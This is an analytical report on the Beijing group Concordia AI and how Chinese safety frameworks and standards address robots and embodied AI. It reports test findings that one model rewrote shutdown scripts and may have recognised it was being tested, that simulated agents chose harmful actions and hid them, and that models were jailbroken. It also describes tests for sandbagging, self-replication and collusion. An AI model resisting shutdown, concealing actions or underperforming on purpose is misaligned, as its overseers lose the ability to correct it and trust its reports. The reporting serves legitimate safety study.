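# Concordia AI on the safety of embodied AI in China

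## Concordia AI, embodied AI and frontier safety frameworks

Concordia AI is a social enterprise in Beijing that works on AI safety and governance. Its reports and newsletter are a main English-language source on how Chinese companies, laboratories and officials handle AI risks. Embodied AI senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot, a drone or a vehicle. Chinese policy documents also use the term "embodied intelligence". China ships nearly all of the world's humanoid robots, while AI developers' safety frameworks were developed around large language models, which usually produce text.

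Concordia AI is well placed to say whether frontier safety frameworks also suit embodied AI, but so far it has answered only partially, in scattered remarks. Most of its remarks on robots describe what Chinese companies, ministries and standards bodies are doing. Readers have to infer much of its view on the frameworks from documents it helped to write.

### What Concordia AI does

Brian Tse is the founder and chief executive of Concordia AI. In *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Tse recalled starting out about ten years earlier at Tsinghua University and a deep-learning hardware company, when excitement over the Go-playing program AlphaGo drew him to governance. He became a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began at Oxford, advised the Partnership on AI, and around 2019 consulted for OpenAI on the release of early language models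 such as GPT-2. Back in Beijing, he worked with the Beijing Academy of AI on one of the first sets of AI ethics principles from a Chinese institution, and founded Concordia AI at about that time. SCAI's biography *Brian Tse* (2025) says he was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he turned to AI safety.

Tse told The Cognitive Revolution that Concordia AI is an "independent social enterprise" with three lines of work. The first is taking part in national standard-setting committees and advising government bodies. The second is helping leading laboratories and companies write safety frameworks, and it wrote one, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, with Shanghai AI Lab. The third is international dialogue. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, Tse called for international red lines in safety testing, in remarks Concordia AI later published. That July, Concordia AI hosted a forum at the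 World AI Conference in Shanghai, whose guests included the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and Shanghai AI Lab's director, Zhou Bowen.

Much of the foreign work falls to Kwan Yee Ng. Oxford AIGI's profile *Kwan Yee Ng* lists dealings with the United Nations, the global AI summits and "Track II" talks, in which experts meet without speaking for their governments. Ng is also listed as a contributor to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In October 2026 a Concordia AI delegation briefed OpenAI staff in San Francisco on China's approach to AI safety. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) relays Politico's report that the American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did.

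Concordia AI also tests models, and developers pay for some of that testing. The Chinese developer DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published in November. The evaluators tested the model through its programming interface, without access to its internals, both with and without extra guardrails. They covered cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The model had weaker dangerous capabilities than the leading models in all five areas, but its defences were poor. Its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 under attacks that adapted to its refusals.

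No area on that list concerns physical action. The closest is a test of whether the model would allow itself to be switched off. It rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 percent of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12 percent with them. Concordia AI urged caution about results like these because the model often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested. The test also involved a file on a computer, which is quite different from a physical stop button on a walking robot.

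### Reading an author with several roles

Concordia AI says that it and DeepSeek agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and that DeepSeek could not review, revise or veto the findings. Those terms are sensible, and the unflattering results on jailbreaks suggest that they held. However, they protect only one set of findings, and an evaluator still has an interest in winning the next commission. Only Concordia AI's own account of the terms is public.

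The overlap of roles matters more for this subject than the fee does. When Concordia AI describes a Chinese standard or a company's safety framework, it may be writing about a committee it sits on or a laboratory it advises. These roles give it knowledge that few outsiders have, but the need to keep that access may influence its published tone, and readers can't easily tell a neutral description of a weak rule from approval of it. The developers it is known to work with mostly build language models, so its thin record on robots may simply reflect who asks for its help. That record doesn't show that Concordia AI considers robots safe or thinks existing frameworks already cover them.

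Descriptions of Concordia AI vary. The organisation issued its first big report as "Concordia Consulting", and its website still offers consulting. In August 2026, the news item *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* called it a "consultancy" while quoting one of its researchers as an outside expert.

### What it publishes

The flagship is a survey called *State of AI Safety in China*, which has had four editions:

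- October 2023. About 160 pages long, it covered domestic governance, international governance and technical research. The executive summary, which a forum post titled *New report on the state of AI safety in China* reproduces, gives the purpose as closing a gap in foreign understanding of Chinese thinking on AI safety.
- May 2024. For this edition Concordia AI collected safety papers with a substantial Chinese contribution from April 2023 onwards. It noted growing attention to frontier risks such as power-seeking and chemical or biological misuse, where earlier evaluations had dwelt on toxicity, bias and content security.
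- 2025. Tse told The Cognitive Revolution that this edition documented around 31 Chinese groups with several safety papers to their name, and that it drew on surveys of Chinese public opinion about AI.
- July 2026. The latest edition came out on the 14th with an interactive companion website.

Other writers use these counts. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), for example, cites Concordia AI's figure of 57 Chinese frontier safety papers in April 2026, compared with around 36 in June 2025.

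Between editions, Concordia AI publishes a newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, which carried a numbered brief every two or three weeks in autumn 2026. Each item in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue from 2026, has a paragraph of background, one on the content of the new rule or report, and one headed "Implications". The first two report on others and the last gives Concordia AI's own reading, which helps separate its two roles. None of the twelve posts from 22 May to 29 October 2026 mentions robots or embodied AI in its title or subtitle. The subjects that recur there are open-weight models (those anyone can download), talks between China and the United States, and loss of control.

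The third regular product is the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which Concordia AI calls China's first third-party platform of its kind. It uses benchmarks and simulated attacks to track misuse and loss-of-control risks in leading models. Concordia AI published the platform's first-quarter report in May 2026, with the headline that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. Version 2.0 followed on 19 July, and by August the headline was that risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold.

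### From an instruction to a movement

Chinese researchers define embodied AI much as others do. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses Lu Cewu and Wang He's definition of it as a system that "perceives and acts based on the physical body" and becomes more adaptable by interacting with its surroundings. The Chinese term can also cover systems with only simulated bodies. The narrower sense, a machine in the physical world, is the one that matters for physical safety. An embodied system that chooses its own steps towards a goal is a physical agent.

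Suppose someone in a kitchen tells a robot to bring the kettle to the table. Microphones pick up the words and cameras capture the room. Laser or radar sensors may measure distance, an inertial unit tracks balance, and the fingers have touch sensors. In the newest designs, all this data goes to a vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions into robot movements. *Embodied AI* (Chang, Arcesati and Junusova, 2026), a report from the German institute MERICS, credits Google DeepMind's RT-2 as the first such model. A language model inside the system matches "kettle" and "table" to objects in the picture. The output is typically a short series of numbers specifying how far to move and turn the hand and whether to close the grip. Control software converts these into motor commands, sensors in the joints measure how the arm actually moved, the cameras take a new picture, and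 the cycle repeats.

Harm can arise at every stage. The request may be malicious, or innocent but badly worded. The camera may miss a child behind the counter. The model may follow an instruction that a stranger has planted in the scene, such as on a printed sign. It may also interpret the request correctly but choose a path that swings boiling water past someone's face. This last case is difficult for safety methods developed for chatbots, because the wording is harmless and a text filter would not catch it. As the robot moves, a motor may push too hard, or the control software may react too late. A company can also withhold a chatbot's bad answer before anyone reads it, but it can't take back a spill after it happens.

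Responsibility is also split between the company that makes the model and the company that builds the robot. Hannas and colleagues describe the Xialan S02, a humanoid from Shenzhen for offices and shopping malls, whose users choose which company's language model runs it. The firm that tested the model may therefore know nothing about the robot's body, while the robot's maker may know little about the model. Hannas and colleagues also count it as an advantage that networked robots can share what they learn in real time, but a fault would spread the same way.

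### How a frontier safety framework works

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In a frontier safety framework, a developer states which severe risks it tests for, what thresholds it uses, and what it will do when a model reaches one. The developer picks a catastrophe, such as an epidemic from an engineered pathogen, and works out how much help from a model would make it likely. That level of help is the red line, which the framework says the model must not cross. Some frameworks also set an early warning indicator, or yellow line, below the red line to give warning before a model reaches it. The indicator might be a score on laboratory troubleshooting that matches a trained biologist's. The developer tests the model during development and before release. A score above the indicator leads to closer testing and stronger safeguards. If a model nears the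 red line, the developer should withhold it or stop training it.

In 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model. A Concordia AI researcher said in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* that, as far as the researcher knew, this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks.

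Frontier safety frameworks call for testing a model, usually apart from any machine it may later control. Their thresholds concern catastrophes, so a robot that breaks one person's arm falls far below them, however badly it has failed.

### Why the question is pressing in China

China's humanoid robot industry has grown quickly. Chang and colleagues put the country's 2025 output at 12,800 robots, about 90 percent of the world total. Xinhua's *China's embodied AI enters critical phase for large-scale application* (2026) reports more than 40,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, or 97 percent of global shipments. The first figure is for production and the second, from a report launched at an industry conference, is for shipments, but the method of counting does not explain a gap that wide. The industry ministry, MIIT, counts more than 400 Chinese humanoid products, over half the global total.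 The Chinese Institute of Electronics expects a market of about 870 billion yuan (128 billion dollars) by 2030.

Where the robots are used matters as much as how many there are. Xinhua reported that machines from the Beijing company ROBOTERA were sorting parcels at more than ten logistics centres. It also reported that customers had bought thousands of Bumi robots online since April. Bumi is a 98-centimetre humanoid that chats with children and teaches them to dance. The article cited industry experts who warned of "serious safety and ethical risks" and called for more research into standards.

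These robots are still limited. In April 2026 Chang and colleagues judged that most humanoids did narrow auxiliary jobs in small trials, and that the robots in the kickboxing videos were usually following a script or a remote operator. The founder of UBTech, a leading maker, rated humanoids in Chinese factories "only half as efficient as humans". Ordinary industrial robots, which are mostly bolted down and good at one task, outnumber humanoids many times over. The severe risks from physical agents are therefore mostly still in the future, though everyday risks are already appearing in homes and warehouses.

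The state is pushing in the same direction. Embodied intelligence entered the premier's annual work report in March 2025 and is a priority in the five-year plan to 2030. Xinhua reported that in June 2026 MIIT and the body that oversees state-owned companies launched an initiative to train and use humanoids in real workplaces. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer (2025) write in *Embodied AI*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that Beijing believes true dominance in AI will come from systems that operate autonomously in the physical world.

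Some Chinese scientists see giving AI a body as a route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. As Hannas and colleagues present the argument, language models learn from descriptions of the world and so miss whatever those descriptions leave out, while a robot learns from the world itself and never runs out of data. Lu and Wang call the lack of physical interaction a bottleneck to AGI. Huang Tiejun, who founded the Beijing Academy of AI, lists embodied models as one of three paths to AGI, along with large data-driven models and brain emulation. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has called embodiment "the only way for the sustainable development of artificial intelligence". A national guide to grading embodied intelligence, issued in October 2024, makes AGI its top level.

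It is uncertain how widely Chinese researchers share this view. Hannas and colleagues selected prominent voices rather than running a survey, and part of the case rests on weaknesses in language models, such as poor reasoning, that have shrunk since they wrote. Tse's account gave the host of The Cognitive Revolution nearly the opposite impression, that the Chinese AI community cares less about AGI than about practical applications. The disagreement matters for safety rules. If Tan is right, the most capable AI systems will eventually have bodies, and a frontier AI framework that ignores bodies will fail to address the systems it is meant to cover. If robots remain useful equipment with a language model inside, ordinary machine-safety law could handle most of the risks.

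## What Concordia AI says about embodied AI, and whom it names

Concordia AI usually discusses embodied AI in a sentence or two within an item on another subject. Its review of 2024 and its 2025 newsletters contain several such passages, and Tse said more in a podcast interview that autumn. Most of these remarks report what other people have said or promised. A few add an interpretation, and none recommends a rule or a test for robots.

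### Remarks up to July 2025

In January 2025 Concordia AI published a review of 2024. Its section on companies recounts what the heads of four Chinese language-model start-ups said about safety at the Beijing Academy of AI's conference in June 2024. Baichuan Intelligence's chief executive compared AGI to nuclear bombs, and Moonshot AI's chief executive raised the possibility of a model with intentions of its own. ModelBest's chief executive focused on the risks that arise once developers deploy models in robots and to end users. Concordia AI reports this last point in half a sentence, without comment.

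The review also includes Concordia AI's own forecast that Chinese safety research might speed up if breakthroughs in AI for science, AI agents or embodied AI caught researchers' attention. AI agents are systems that work through many-step tasks with little supervision, usually by operating software. Concordia AI thought it difficult to predict which research directions would become popular. It reported 17 safety papers in 2024 with "agent" in the title but gave no figure for embodied AI.

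Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter issue on the first three months of the year, covers the work report in which the premier first mentioned embodied AI. Concordia AI observed that the report did not address AI safety, and found this unsurprising at meetings about broad economic policy. In July, Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), Li spoke of the transformative potential of language models, embodied AI and multimodal systems, which handle images or sound as well as text. He also said that humanity should always control AI. Both the report and the speech presented embodied AI as something to develop, and Li's remarks on safety were about AI in general.

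The issue in between, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* (2025), describes a study relevant to robots, though it does not mention them. Researchers from China and Singapore tested how five open models that reason about images as well as text responded to unsafe requests and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. The reasoning models were 37 percent more likely to comply than the models they were built on. Concordia AI had reported a more encouraging result in the previous issue. A team at Xi'an Jiaotong University found components inside vision-language models that respond to unsafe prompts, and used them to build a detector that cut the success rate of attacks from 80 percent to under 5 percent. Developers often build robot controllers on top of vision-language models, so both findings probably apply to robots to some degree, although Concordia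 AI does not draw that inference.

### Tse's interview in autumn 2025

In October 2025 the host of The Cognitive Revolution asked Tse which Chinese safety research took a notably different approach from Western work. Tse replied that about 95 percent of it was "pretty similar", but he picked out embodied AI as a difference and said more Chinese papers had dealt with its risks in the previous half-year. He mentioned aligning embodied AI with human values and jailbreaking robots that run on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that also power chatbots. In such a jailbreak, the attacker words a request so that the model plans a movement it would normally refuse to plan.

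Tse did not explain how he arrived at 95 percent, and the other 5 percent may not all be about robots. As a rough guide to scale, 5 percent of the 36 or so papers Concordia AI counted for June 2025 is about two, so the increase could be real and still involve only a handful of teams. The host asked for particular papers or people to follow up, but Tse named none. He also resisted the host's suggestion that the West had a blind spot here, saying he was sure there was plenty of such work elsewhere.

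The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), the host's account of a two-week visit, includes two later examples of the trend Tse described, both Chinese papers on vision-language-action models. *When Alignment Fails* (November 2025) is about attacks on these models through more than one kind of input. *STRONG-VLA* (April 2026) is about training them to withstand such disturbances. The host chose the papers, so they can't show how big the trend is.

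When the conversation turned to humanoids, Tse talked mostly about public events and jobs, and injuries did not come up. He recalled Unitree's robots dancing on national television at Chinese New Year. He said a race between humanoids and human runners had shown how much the machines still had to improve, and he thought such contests were useful real-world benchmarks that cut through hype. He also described anxiety about work, including a protest by people in central China who feared that self-driving cars would take drivers' jobs.

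Tse's most concrete remark about acceptable physical risk concerned self-driving cars, which are also embodied AI. He rated the best Chinese ones as comparable to those of the American company Waymo and saw regulation as one of the main bottlenecks. He thought being a little safer than human drivers would not be enough, and that the cars might have to be ten times safer before the public felt comfortable. He added that Chinese cities had set up experimental zones to test different levels of automation, in line with China's habit of testing policies locally before adopting them nationally.

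Regulators usually judge dangerous machines this way, by counting accidents, comparing them with the human record and requiring the machines to do better by some margin. A red line in a frontier safety framework can't work that way, because a catastrophe that has never happened has no accident record. Tse did not say whether humanoids should have to meet a standard like the one for cars.

### The AI Safety Commitments

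Tse's best evidence that Chinese industry was thinking about embodied risk was the AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary pledges. The AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), a Chinese industry body, launched them in December 2024. Its main partner in this work is CAICT, an MIIT think tank whose full name is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Seventeen companies endorsed the first version, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai).

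Concordia AI summarised the pledges when they were new. The companies agreed to:

- give resources to dedicated safety teams;
- test their systems rigorously, for instance by having people attack them;
- strengthen data security;
- make AI software and hardware more secure;
- be more transparent and allow outside oversight;
- advance research on frontier AI safety, particularly for AI agents and embodied AI.

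Embodied AI therefore came under the promise on research. A company could keep that promise by paying for a few studies, whether or not it worked on robots. The general promise on testing arguably extends to a robot that runs the company's model, but Concordia AI's summary doesn't cover that.

CAICT then asked the companies to describe their safety teams and evaluation datasets by 15 March 2025. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk and pointed to the frontier safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic. Concordia AI called the commitments Chinese industry's strongest collective position yet on AI safety, but acknowledged that nobody could enforce them. It also noted that the international commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit, which three Chinese firms had signed, put more emphasis on thresholds for critical risks.

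A revised version was released at the World AI Conference in July 2025, at a session run by the China AI Safety and Development Association. This coalition of Chinese institutions presents itself as the country's counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes. According to Concordia AI, the first five commitments were unchanged, and a new seventh dealt with international dialogue. The sixth was broadened to cover "preventing safety and security risks in frontier fields" and closer assessment of how people might abuse AI systems in high-risk settings. However, the references to agents and embodied AI were removed.

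About two months later, Tse told The Cognitive Revolution the opposite, that the latest version highlighted risks from agentic and embodied AI. He took this as a sign that companies expected their models to enter the physical world at some point and thought it was time to start on safety and policy measures.

Tse seems to have meant the July text, because he said that more than 20 companies had signed. Only the July version had that many, after five new signatories joined the original 17. But his description of the content fits the December text. The newsletter is more reliable on the content, because its writers compared the two versions commitment by commitment and quoted the new wording, while Tse was answering a question in conversation. Both could still be right if embodied AI appears elsewhere in the revised document, such as in a preamble, because the newsletter reports the deletion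 only for the sixth commitment. The full text of the revision would settle the matter.

Concordia AI did not explain the deletion, but it mildly criticized the new version for leaving its frontier risks undefined. "Frontier fields" could include robots, so the companies may not have dropped the subject, but the deletion removed the one phrase outsiders could have used to hold them accountable for it. CAICT and AIIA also put 43 common practices for carrying out the commitments on a website, but Concordia AI found them too generic to show what any individual company does.

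It is also unclear whether DeepSeek backed the revision. Concordia AI describes the five newcomers (Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE) as joining the original group, which would include DeepSeek. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes DeepSeek as conspicuously absent from the second round. It also notes that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, which is a reason not to expect too much from a voluntary promise about robots.

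### Standards for agents

The December 2024 pledge addressed agents and embodied AI together. The standards work that Concordia AI has described since then is further along for agents than for embodied AI.

Much of this work takes place in TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, which also writes AI safety standards. In January 2025 it released a draft map of 24 current and future standards. Concordia AI welcomed the plans for standards on loss of control, agent safety, multimodal safety and safety guardrails. One proposed guide to building guardrails would address loss of control, but Concordia AI couldn't tell whether anyone was writing it. An AI standards committee under MIIT released its own draft plan in March, which included the safety of agent applications and allowed two to three years to complete the standards, a timetable Concordia AI called a promising sign.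 Concordia AI did not include embodied AI among the frontier topics it picked out from either plan.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026) gives TC260's priorities for 2026:

- classifying and grading the security of AI applications;
- assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is;
- the security of AI services that imitate human interaction;
- agent safety;
- AI safety guardrails;
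- data security and the protection of personal information.

A robot could come under several of these, but none is specifically about embodied AI. The same issue introduces the leaders of TC260's AI safety working group. Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab is the chair, and the vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national computer emergency response team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and an information-security testing centre. None of these is a robotics organisation. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks. Concordia AI has a connection to the group, because Zhou's laboratory is its partner on the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework.

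Later in 2026 Concordia AI covered a TC260 report on agent security, which it described as mainly about near-term operational problems: data leaks, agents using tools without permission, and failures that spread from one system to another. The report also recommends limits on how far agents may act on their own and ways for people to intervene. Concordia AI read these recommendations as a sign of some concern about loss of human control. The report proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years, on subjects such as testing agents, connecting them securely and classifying their applications. Concordia AI expected a basic security framework to come first.

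Limits on autonomy and a means of intervention would be useful on robots too, but a standard that deals mainly with leaks and software permissions won't limit how fast a robot's arm may swing near a child. Concordia AI's own events have followed the same trend towards agents. In July 2026, according to its list of posts, it held a "Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum" in Shanghai.

### The actors by kind

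The table sorts the main Chinese actors that appear in these newsletters, the review of 2024 and Tse's interview. Actors in the second column have at least spoken or made a promise about the safety of embodied AI.

| Kind of actor | Linked to the safety of embodied AI | Linked to AI safety, but not to robots | Linked to robots, but not to their safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | ModelBest; the 17 original signatories, through their joint pledge | The five signatories that joined in July 2025 | Unitree |
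| Industry bodies and think tanks | AIIA and CAICT, through the December 2024 pledge | China AI Safety and Development Association | |
| Research groups | None by name | Shanghai AI Lab; teams at Tsinghua and Xi'an Jiaotong universities; Beijing Institute for General AI | |
| Standards bodies | | TC260; the AI standards committee under MIIT | |
| Government | | Cyberspace Administration of China | The premier and the central government, in speeches and plans |

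The gap among research groups is the most surprising, because Tse considered embodied risk the distinctive part of Chinese safety research. The researchers Concordia AI names work on related problems. Xu Wei's group at Tsinghua, for example, helped run 14,400 simulated decisions with 12 language models acting as agents in crises such as wars and pandemics. Concordia AI reported that many of the models chose harmful actions and then tried to conceal them. A researcher at the Beijing Institute for General AI spoke at a 2024 conference about the risks of several agents working together.

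The signatory companies' link to embodied AI is weak. Concordia AI does not say which of the 17 carried out any research on it. ModelBest is linked to it by one executive's remark. Unitree is probably the best-known robot maker Tse mentioned. Tse cited its dancing robots and its place among Hangzhou's "six little dragons", a popular label for a group of successful start-ups.

The Cyberspace Administration of China is the regulator with the most direct power over AI products. Tse told The Cognitive Revolution that the agency must approve a public chatbot before release, after tests against a national standard with 31 risks. A model used only for internal research or between businesses does not need this approval. If the same rule applies to robots, a toy that chats with customers might need approval for its conversation, while the model in a warehouse robot would not. The tests mostly cover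 the content a model generates. Concordia AI describes the TC260 document behind them as concerned with matters such as political content, discrimination and commercial violations.

Concordia AI mentions the central government mainly as a promoter of robots. Tse summarised the government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, which calls for fully autonomous factories, smart logistics, and drones and robots in farming.

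### Counting groups and papers

Concordia AI keeps a database of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety, and counted about seven a month in 2023 and 18 a month in 2024. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), which Concordia AI published that May, had put the average for the preceding six months at nearly 15. By mid-2026 the database showed 50 to 60 a month, according to The Cognitive Revolution.

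The number of key research groups rose from 11 in May 2024 to 24 that December, and Tse put it at around 31 in 2025. To be counted in 2024, a group needed at least one researcher who was the "anchor author" of three or more frontier safety papers. Most of the groups were university laboratories, though the number in private companies grew from two to five during 2024. Tse listed Beijing, Shanghai, Hangzhou, Shenzhen and Hong Kong as the top five cities for this work.

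None of these totals separates out embodied AI. The review of 2024 discusses alignment, robustness and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and counts papers on agents by their titles, but has no figure for robots. Concordia AI's counting method may also miss some relevant work. A robotics laboratory with one or two papers on jailbreaking would not qualify as a key group. Research on collision avoidance or safe grip strength probably wouldn't count as frontier AI safety, although it may prevent more injuries than the research that does.

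In January 2025, Concordia AI thought publication might have levelled off and suggested embodied AI as one of the subjects that could make it grow again. Output has roughly tripled since then. It is unclear from the totals how much of the growth, if any, came from work on robots.

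## The frontier frameworks Concordia AI co-wrote, applied to robots

Concordia AI has written frameworks with Chinese AI developers that set out what it wants developers to do about severe risks. It published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Shanghai AI Lab in July 2025, and they released version 2.0 in July 2026. In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published a companion framework for open-weight models. All three documents are for developers of general-purpose models. A robot maker could use much of the procedure, but the documents cover few of the everyday hazards robots pose.

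### The 2025 framework

Concordia AI presents the 2025 framework as guidance to help developers of general-purpose models handle the severe risks those models might pose. Its six steps are identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing the model, evaluating the result, mitigating the risk and governing the whole process. It builds on what Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, calls the "45-degree law", the idea that safety should improve in proportion to capability.

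AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the project's web page, divides the risks into four domains:

- Misuse, in which outsiders deliberately use a model to cause harm.
- Loss of control, which may come about gradually as human oversight fades, or because a system actively undermines it.
- Accidents, which result from operational failures, a model's misjudgement or improper human operation. The definition covers only AI in critical infrastructure, where one failure could set off a chain of catastrophes.
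- Systemic risks, which arise when widespread AI no longer fits existing social, economic and legal institutions.

A robot's mistakes fit best under accidents, because that definition includes misjudgements by a model. But the category is limited to critical infrastructure, which excludes most robots. It might cover a robot that turned the wrong valve in a power station, but would not cover one that knocked over an elderly person.

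A developer sets thresholds by considering together where the model will run (the deployment environment), who or what could trigger harm (the threat source), and what the model can do (the enabling capability). *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Lab's technical report accompanying the framework, explains how this analysis leads to red lines, which are unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines, which are concrete scenarios that could contribute to those outcomes.

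The lines divide models into three zones. A developer may deploy a green-zone model routinely but should keep monitoring it. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. For a red-zone model, the developer must suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk enough.

### Tests of language models and software agents

Concordia AI's technical staff contributed to the July 2025 report, which applied these zones to 18 language models from Chinese, American and French developers. No model reached the red zone.

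| Area | What the laboratory tested | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Hacking puzzles and autonomous attacks | All models below the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical risks | Hazardous knowledge, refusals, and correcting laboratory procedures | Most models possibly in the yellow zone |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models in conversation | Most models in the yellow zone |
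| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure and deliberately underperforming in tests | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Appearing to share the developer's goal while pursuing another | All models below the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Copying the model and its software to other computers | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
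| Collusion | Several agents committing fraud together | No zone given |

These seven areas fall under misuse, loss of control and systemic risk. The laboratory ran no tests under accidents, the domain most relevant to a robot's mistakes. A few of the models, such as GPT-4o, could also process images and sound, but none was a vision-language-action model, and the laboratory did not connect any of them to a robot.

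The laboratory updated its tests in February 2026 in version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined 13 newer language models and revised five of the seven areas, citing the spread of AI agents as one reason. They also monitored agents running on the OpenClaw software as they interacted on Moltbook, an online community for AI agents, and found that these interactions might not make the agents less safe.

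Another of their new tests is more relevant to robots. Liu and colleagues studied agents that store memories of past tasks and build their own tools. Such agents can learn unsafe shortcuts or reuse a harmful tool, and reminders to behave safely gave only superficial protection. A household robot that learned from its own successes could plausibly pick up unsafe shortcuts too, such as carrying hot drinks faster after earlier trips drew no complaints. However, the tests involved software agents and again included no embodied system.

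Concordia AI's own risk monitor has a similar focus. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which summarises the monitor's first report, describes tests of models from 15 developers in the third quarter of 2025. It describes the monitor's focus as catastrophic risks, and the tests covered cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The benchmarks it names test, for example, whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities, can troubleshoot biology experiments and will refuse dangerous chemistry questions. For loss of control, the monitor uses a test of honesty, on the grounds that a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. None of these benchmarks measures physical action.

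The monitor's jailbreaking results may still matter for robots. It tested each model against 31 jailbreaking methods, and only 40 percent of the models scored above 80, where a higher score means stronger safeguards. A robot built on one of the weaker models may have the same weakness, although the monitor can't show how often a successful jailbreak would lead to a dangerous movement.

### Version 2.0 and the open-weight companion

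Version 2.0 keeps the six steps. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists five areas covered by Version 2.0's red lines: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control. Concordia AI used nearly the same five areas to assess DeepSeek's model. Version 2.0 also identifies accident risks, but the paper lists no red line for them.

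For models in the yellow zone, version 2.0 relies on checking users' identities, restricting the programming interface's inputs and outputs, and overseeing where and how customers deploy the model. Its internal governance consists of risk committees, review boards and lines of accountability. Tse and colleagues point out that many of these measures assume the developer still controls the model after release. Once anyone can download the weights, the developer can no longer monitor the model's use or withdraw it.

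The companion framework adapts each step to that situation. Five of its contributors work at Concordia AI and three at Z.ai. The framework applies only to open-weight general-purpose models whose capabilities in risky domains approach or match the frontier. Tse and colleagues cover misuse and accidents but leave out loss of control and systemic risks, because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes these worse. They promise to add both if such evidence appears.

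Their accident category is broader than the one on the 2025 framework's web page and suits robots better. It includes fine-tuning (further training on new data), which can weaken a model's safety training even when the data is harmless, and flaws that spread because many products depend on the same few models. Robot makers fine-tune general models to produce movements, so both problems could affect them.

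The thresholds require an overall judgement rather than a score. Tse and colleagues add societal resilience to the three earlier considerations, which is how well a society can withstand and recover from harm caused by AI. A model crosses the threshold when its setting, its likely abusers and its capabilities together exceed that resilience. Because strangers can remove an open model's safeguards, a developer should treat it as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. The developer may release a green-zone model in full, must stage or restrict the release of a yellow-zone model, and must suspend or postpone the release of a red-zone model.

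The companion does not mention robots or physical action. Its most relevant point is that a model can become much more or less risky when its deployment setting changes, even if its capabilities stay the same. Putting a chatbot's model into a robot is surely such a change. Tse and colleagues also count "system integration failures" among the possible sources of harm, and warn of cascading failures if someone embeds a modified model in a critical system. Their examples of deployment settings are healthcare, finance and unregulated personal projects. A robot maker could draw conclusions about its own product from these passages, but would find no guidance on speed, force or heat.

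### An illustration: the care robot

In a hypothetical case, a developer releases an update to its open-weight model that judges distances slightly worse than before. A robot maker fine-tunes the updated model to control an arm and installs it in a care home. The robot lets go of a bowl of soup before a resident has hold of it, and the soup scalds the resident. Over the next few months, other makers adopt the update, until it is running in thousands of robots.

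The six steps of the 2025 framework, together with the open-weight companion, would work roughly as follows:

1. Identification. The accident domain covers a model's misjudgement, so a developer that had robots in mind might think of a dropped bowl. One scald in a care home is not a cascading catastrophe in critical infrastructure, however, and the developer could reasonably leave it off the list. The later spread of the fault is the kind of accident the companion describes.
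2. Thresholds. The red lines deal with dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and AI that escapes control. No number of scalds would cross one of them, and none of the areas provides for a limit on how hot a bowl a robot may carry.
3. Analysis. The developer might discover that the updated model lies or helps hackers. It would not discover the grip problem, because nothing in the tests involves handing an object to a person. Tse and colleagues do want developers to re-test the affected parts of a model after a material change in its training data, training methods, design, tools or method of release. That rule could apply to the update, but a robot body is not on the list of changes.
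4. Evaluation. If the update made the model no more dangerous in the tested areas, it would stay in the green zone. The developer could publish the weights in full, and the scald would not change the model's zone.
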